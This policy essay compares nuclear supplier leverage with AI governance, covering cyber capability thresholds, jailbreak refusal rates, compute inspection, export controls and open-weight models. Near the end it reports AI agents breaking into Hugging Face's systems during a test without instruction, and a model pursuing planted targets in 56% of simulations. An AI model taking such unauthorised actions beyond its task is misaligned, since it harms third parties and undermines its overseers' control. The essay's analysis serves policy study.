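Taiwan gave in to American demands in 1977 partly because the United States controlled the fuel for its reactors. A supplier could put the same kind of pressure on a country that broke an AI agreement only if five conditions held, as they largely did for Taiwan. The dangerous step must be separable from civil use, others must detect a breach in time, and the country must still depend on outside supply. Suppliers must also act together, and they must enforce their terms even when this harms their other aims. Events in 2026 bear on all five conditions. In June the US government cut off foreign access to two frontier models, and in September OpenAI rated one of its own models a critical risk for the first time.

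### Is any AI weapon-grade?

The nearest AI equivalent of weapon-grade uranium is a capability threshold, which describes something dangerous a model can do. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the High threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk. For models that reach the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development.

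For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

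OpenAI decided to release Astra but to limit its most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first. Network defenders would get access next, through a programme called Daybreak Blue. This resembles selling reactor fuel while keeping the enrichment plant at home, but the separation is much weaker. The owner of a light water reactor can't extract plutonium without a reprocessing plant, but Astra's ordinary users work with a model that can write exploits, and OpenAI relies on trained refusals, filters and monitoring to keep them from using that ability.

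Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's restrictions, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance is probably lower, because many attempts resemble one another and the filters would catch some of the rest. The filters also stop some legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

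Anthropic, another leading developer, offers the same model to the public as Fable 5, with safeguards, and to vetted government cyber-defenders and research partners as Mythos 5, without restrictions (am.ee, *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, 2026). Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects that someone will eventually find a method that defeats all its safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026).

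The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She writes that most proliferation crises were disputes over where the line was, and that governments settled it through political, legal and technical negotiation. India's "peaceful" explosion and Iran's enrichment plants both support her view. AI had a similar dispute in June 2026, when US officials believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said the method was essentially to ask the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day.

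Röhrlich's argument is a good answer to the objection that AI can't have such a line because nature didn't provide one. But the nuclear negotiators were arguing about points on a scale that all of them could measure. Iran and its critics agreed that it had enriched uranium to 60% and disagreed about whether it should. Two laboratories that test the same AI model, by contrast, can disagree about what it can do. Nobody has negotiated OpenAI's threshold with the company, either. It wrote the definition, led the assessment, and has a group of its own leaders oversee the process.

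AI meets this condition only in part, and only while a model stays on its developer's servers. An open-weight model comes without the developer's filters and monitoring, and anyone who downloads it can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

### What inspectors could see

Large training runs are the easiest part of AI to monitor, because they need thousands of specialised chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is optimistic about checking them because of what governments accepted in nuclear arms control. Nearly all states have told inspectors where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Disclosing the address of a data centre should be no harder. Baker roughly estimates that inspections would directly cost no more than what states already accept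 for nuclear safeguards.

To prepare, engineers would have to develop affordable ways to check what a chip has done without exposing its owner's data. Governments would have to set up a limited inspection system early so they could expand it quickly when they wanted to. He points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. That is a reason to start soon, but those early systems repeatedly missed undeclared plants.

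Having no inspectors is worse. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme under it until defectors revealed the work (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

Much of the equipment that inspectors would need isn't ready. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose chips with built-in limits on how much computing they can contribute to a training run, but acknowledge that such hardware needs more research and that any fixed threshold goes out of date as developers learn to do the same with less computing. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that now takes 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold, would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and its developer would not have to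 report it. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but each time they would bring in more developers whose work is harmless.

Even if a chip reports its location correctly, inspectors may not know who is using it. A customer in Shenzhen, for example, could be using a chip in Malaysia. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export rules because Chinese companies could use advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, unless the company involved is headquartered in the United States (HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*).

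A company that hosts its own model can read what customers ask, and Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. Nuclear inspectors have never had such a detailed record of what a customer was trying to do. But foreign governments may not want an American company to store their questions, and each company's record covers only its own models.

Tests of finished models are less dependable. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built another version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. That version will become outdated too. A perfect score also doesn't show how much further the model's ability extends. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous capabilities can't cover failures that nobody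 has thought of.

Governments could detect a large secret training run if they built a system to look for one, but they are unlikely to detect someone who copies a finished model, retrains it slightly and misuses it in private.

### What a supplier can take back

Anthropic received a US government directive on 12 June 2026 to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Indian companies lost access days after Anthropic had offered it to them, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

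A country can store several years of reactor fuel, but nobody can stockpile a hosted model, so a supplier can withdraw it faster than almost anything in the nuclear trade. Other kinds of AI help are much harder to take back:

| Form of help | Can the supplier withdraw it? | How fast? | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model access | Yes | Within hours | Work already done with the model, including answers that could help train another one |
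| Rented computing power | Yes, if the supplier controls the data centre | Hours or days | Any model the customer has trained and copied elsewhere, and the engineers' experience |
| Exported chips | Only future chips, repairs and updates | Years, as the chips become outdated | The chips, the models trained on them, and experience of running a data centre |
| Open-weight models | No, only later versions | Never | The model itself and the ability to adapt it |

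Engineers could make exported chips easier to control with what Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing, under which a chip would stop working unless its owner kept getting new licences. Buyers would presumably want a discount on such chips.

Speed matters less if the customer can replace what it has lost. In June, Anthropic's other models kept running, and the company said that rival models could find the same flaws that had alarmed the government. In the inequality from the nuclear cases, B > d × e × C, the damage C is the difference in value between the model a country loses and the best one it can still get. If a frontier model is worth $10 billion a year to a country and the best substitute is worth $9 billion, a cut-off costs it $1 billion a year. A country that loses its reactor fuel has no comparable substitute.

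Dependence may grow as companies and governments hand more of their work to AI. But the June order gave customers a reason to avoid becoming dependent. In response, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, raised the issue of technological sovereignty and pointed to his government's £1.1 billion investment in AI chips. Brazil had reacted similarly to American fuel policy in the 1970s.

Neither Britain nor the Indian companies had broken any promise. The directive applied to foreigners regardless of what they had done with the models. A country that can lose its AI supply even when it keeps its promises may conclude that good behaviour won't help, as South Africa's leaders did about sanctions.

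### Rival suppliers and open models

Any country that loses access to American models can download open-weight models instead. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the gap was about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag varies by task, and was about seven months on a test of interpreting photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

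The average may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But it also cautions that the companies hosting open models for private tests sometimes run them poorly, which would make the gap look wider than it is.

Even eight months is short compared with the decades for which a reactor owner needs fuel. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, could do many of the programming tasks on which Anthropic had built its revenue. If open-weight models trail Astra in cyber skills by four to eight months, one will reach the Critical level between January and May 2027. That is a guess based on general tests, and the lag in cyber skills could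 be longer or shorter.

China is therefore a rival supplier of AI in a way it wasn't of reactors. It chose to help Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme specifically, whereas a Chinese company that publishes a model's weights supplies every country at once, including any that the United States later cuts off. American companies can publish weights too, so an agreement between the two governments would be necessary but not sufficient to cut a country off.

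In September 2026 the US and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The US text uses the term "super intelligence", which President Trump prefers, while the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Later that month he said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

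These are useful steps, especially the incident channel, which could pass on warnings that no inspector could give. But none of the announced terms requires either country to withhold anything from a third country, so the steps are more like a Cold War hotline than the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Rivals can still agree on stricter rules. The Soviet Union took part in the nuclear suppliers' first meetings in the 1970s because it also wanted fewer countries to have the bomb. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, think a comparable agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and see some benefit in restraint. Time is also a problem, because an AI model can lose its lead in less than a year. Röhrlich notes that it took more than a decade after the Second World War to set up the first international nuclear authority.

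### The price of enforcement

Like the IAEA, an international AI agency could report a breach but not punish it, so the supplying countries would have to be willing to act.

The June order is some evidence that the United States has that will. It disabled the best product of Anthropic, a leading American company, which said it had deployed the product to hundreds of millions of people. The US National Security Agency reportedly lost its own access to Mythos. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

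However, the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the administration had responded by putting it on a national security blacklist. Outsiders can't tell how much the order was motivated by concern about the model and how much by the dispute. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

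Policy towards China shows the competing pressures more clearly. According to US media reports, Trump put off tougher limits on chips before he met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. He told reporters that he didn't think "you want to insult China just before you get there". Bessent complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict some Nvidia chips. Trump also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

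China can also retaliate. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). South Korea and Taiwan had no comparable means of retaliating against US enforcement in the 1970s.

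The United States may still enforce its terms. The November rule took effect on the day the two presidents met. But the exemption for American companies and the delay to tougher limits look much like the waivers for Pakistan. Trump has also said he is reluctant to add new safeguards on AI because he wants to preserve American leadership. A government that thinks it is in a race will find it hard to punish a useful partner or turn away a large customer.

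Companies face the same conflict. OpenAI did slow its own work for safety in August 2026, when it paused some frontier training for two weeks and held back larger runs for longer. It restarted its large run on 28 August and announced four days later that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Its judgement may well have been right, but no outsider had the authority to overrule it.

### What the nuclear record can support

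Miller found no significant link between power reactors and nuclear weapons, but for most of the period he covers, governments were working hard to prevent such a link through conditions of sale, inspections and threats. His result is therefore evidence about the combined effect of reactors and these efforts. It can't show what would have happened if suppliers had sold the same reactors to anyone who wanted them, and it is even weaker support for sharing AI without similar institutions.

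The institutions may explain only part of the nuclear record, since many countries with reactors probably never wanted a bomb. AI suppliers can't count on such weak demand, because the abilities that make a model valuable often make it dangerous too. A power station can supply electricity without bringing a country any nearer to separated plutonium, but a model that is excellent at finding software flaws is useful to both a bank and an intelligence agency. Demand for help with making pathogens should be weaker, since few governments want anyone to have that help. The nuclear record may therefore be a better guide to limits on biological uses than on cyber uses.

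Fuhrmann's studies of nuclear aid add a warning, because AI help could also leave a country with new skills and little to lose.

Suppose the United States offers a middle-income country hosted access to a frontier model and training for 500 engineers. In return, the country admits inspectors to its data centres and promises not to build an AI system for attacking foreign networks. Its government would value such a system at $2.5 billion, but building one would cost $3 billion, so it wouldn't try without the deal. The training cuts the cost to $2 billion, so the country would now gain $0.5 billion by breaking its promise, before any penalty.

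Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of detecting a violation in time, the United States has a 40% chance of acting on what they find, and losing the model would cost the recipient country $4 billion. The expected penalty for breaking its promise is then 0.5 × 0.4 × $4 billion, or $0.8 billion. That is more than the country would gain by breaking it, so it keeps its promise. Miller's account of reactors would predict this result, because the fear of losing something valuable outweighs the extra temptation that comes with having it.

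Now suppose that a free open-weight model can do most of the same tasks, so losing the American one would cost only $1 billion. The expected penalty falls to $0.2 billion, and the government builds a system that it wouldn't have attempted without the deal. Fuhrmann's findings give reason to worry about this outcome. Firmness wouldn't solve the problem, because even if the United States were certain to act, the expected penalty would rise only to $0.5 billion, the same as the gain.

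In this example, which uses invented numbers, the harm comes from the training. Without it, the system would still cost more than it was worth, however good the open models became. A careful supplier would therefore offer the use of a model first, and teach lasting skills only if the country had a lot to lose by breaking its word. The country would probably prefer the opposite order, and could look for a supplier that offers it.

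### Where the comparison breaks

The nuclear conditions restrain governments, which could lose electricity supplies, trade and alliances. Private companies develop most frontier AI, and private users may be the ones who misuse it. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital has little reason to care whether his country keeps its access. The supplier can close his account, but threatening to cut off the whole country helps only if its government can police people like him.

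A more fundamental difference is that stolen model weights can be copied any number of times at almost no cost, whereas a thief with enough plutonium for one bomb can make only one. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, points out that Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme. He expects that key ideas in AI would leak to rivals even if developers were as careful as the Manhattan Project was.

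Falling prices also weaken suppliers' influence. Centrifuges became easier to build too, but that took decades. An AI supplier can keep some influence by always having something better to offer, but it can't use that influence to keep a fixed level of dangerous capability, such as Astra's skill at breaking into computers, out of reach for long.

Suppliers can also be a source of the danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cyber skills. No customer had asked them to. OpenAI now plans for the possibility that a model like Astra could do severe harm, either because malicious people use it or because it takes unauthorised action of its own, possibly before release. In a later simulation, OpenAI planted tempting targets around the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach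 them in 56% of tests. Astra never did, which is encouraging, though OpenAI was testing its own model.

A customer's promises don't protect against an accident at the supplier. The NPT requires inspections in the countries that gave up nuclear weapons, but not in the five that kept them. If governments copied that arrangement for AI, inspectors would visit the customers' data centres but not the company whose test led to the attack on Hugging Face.
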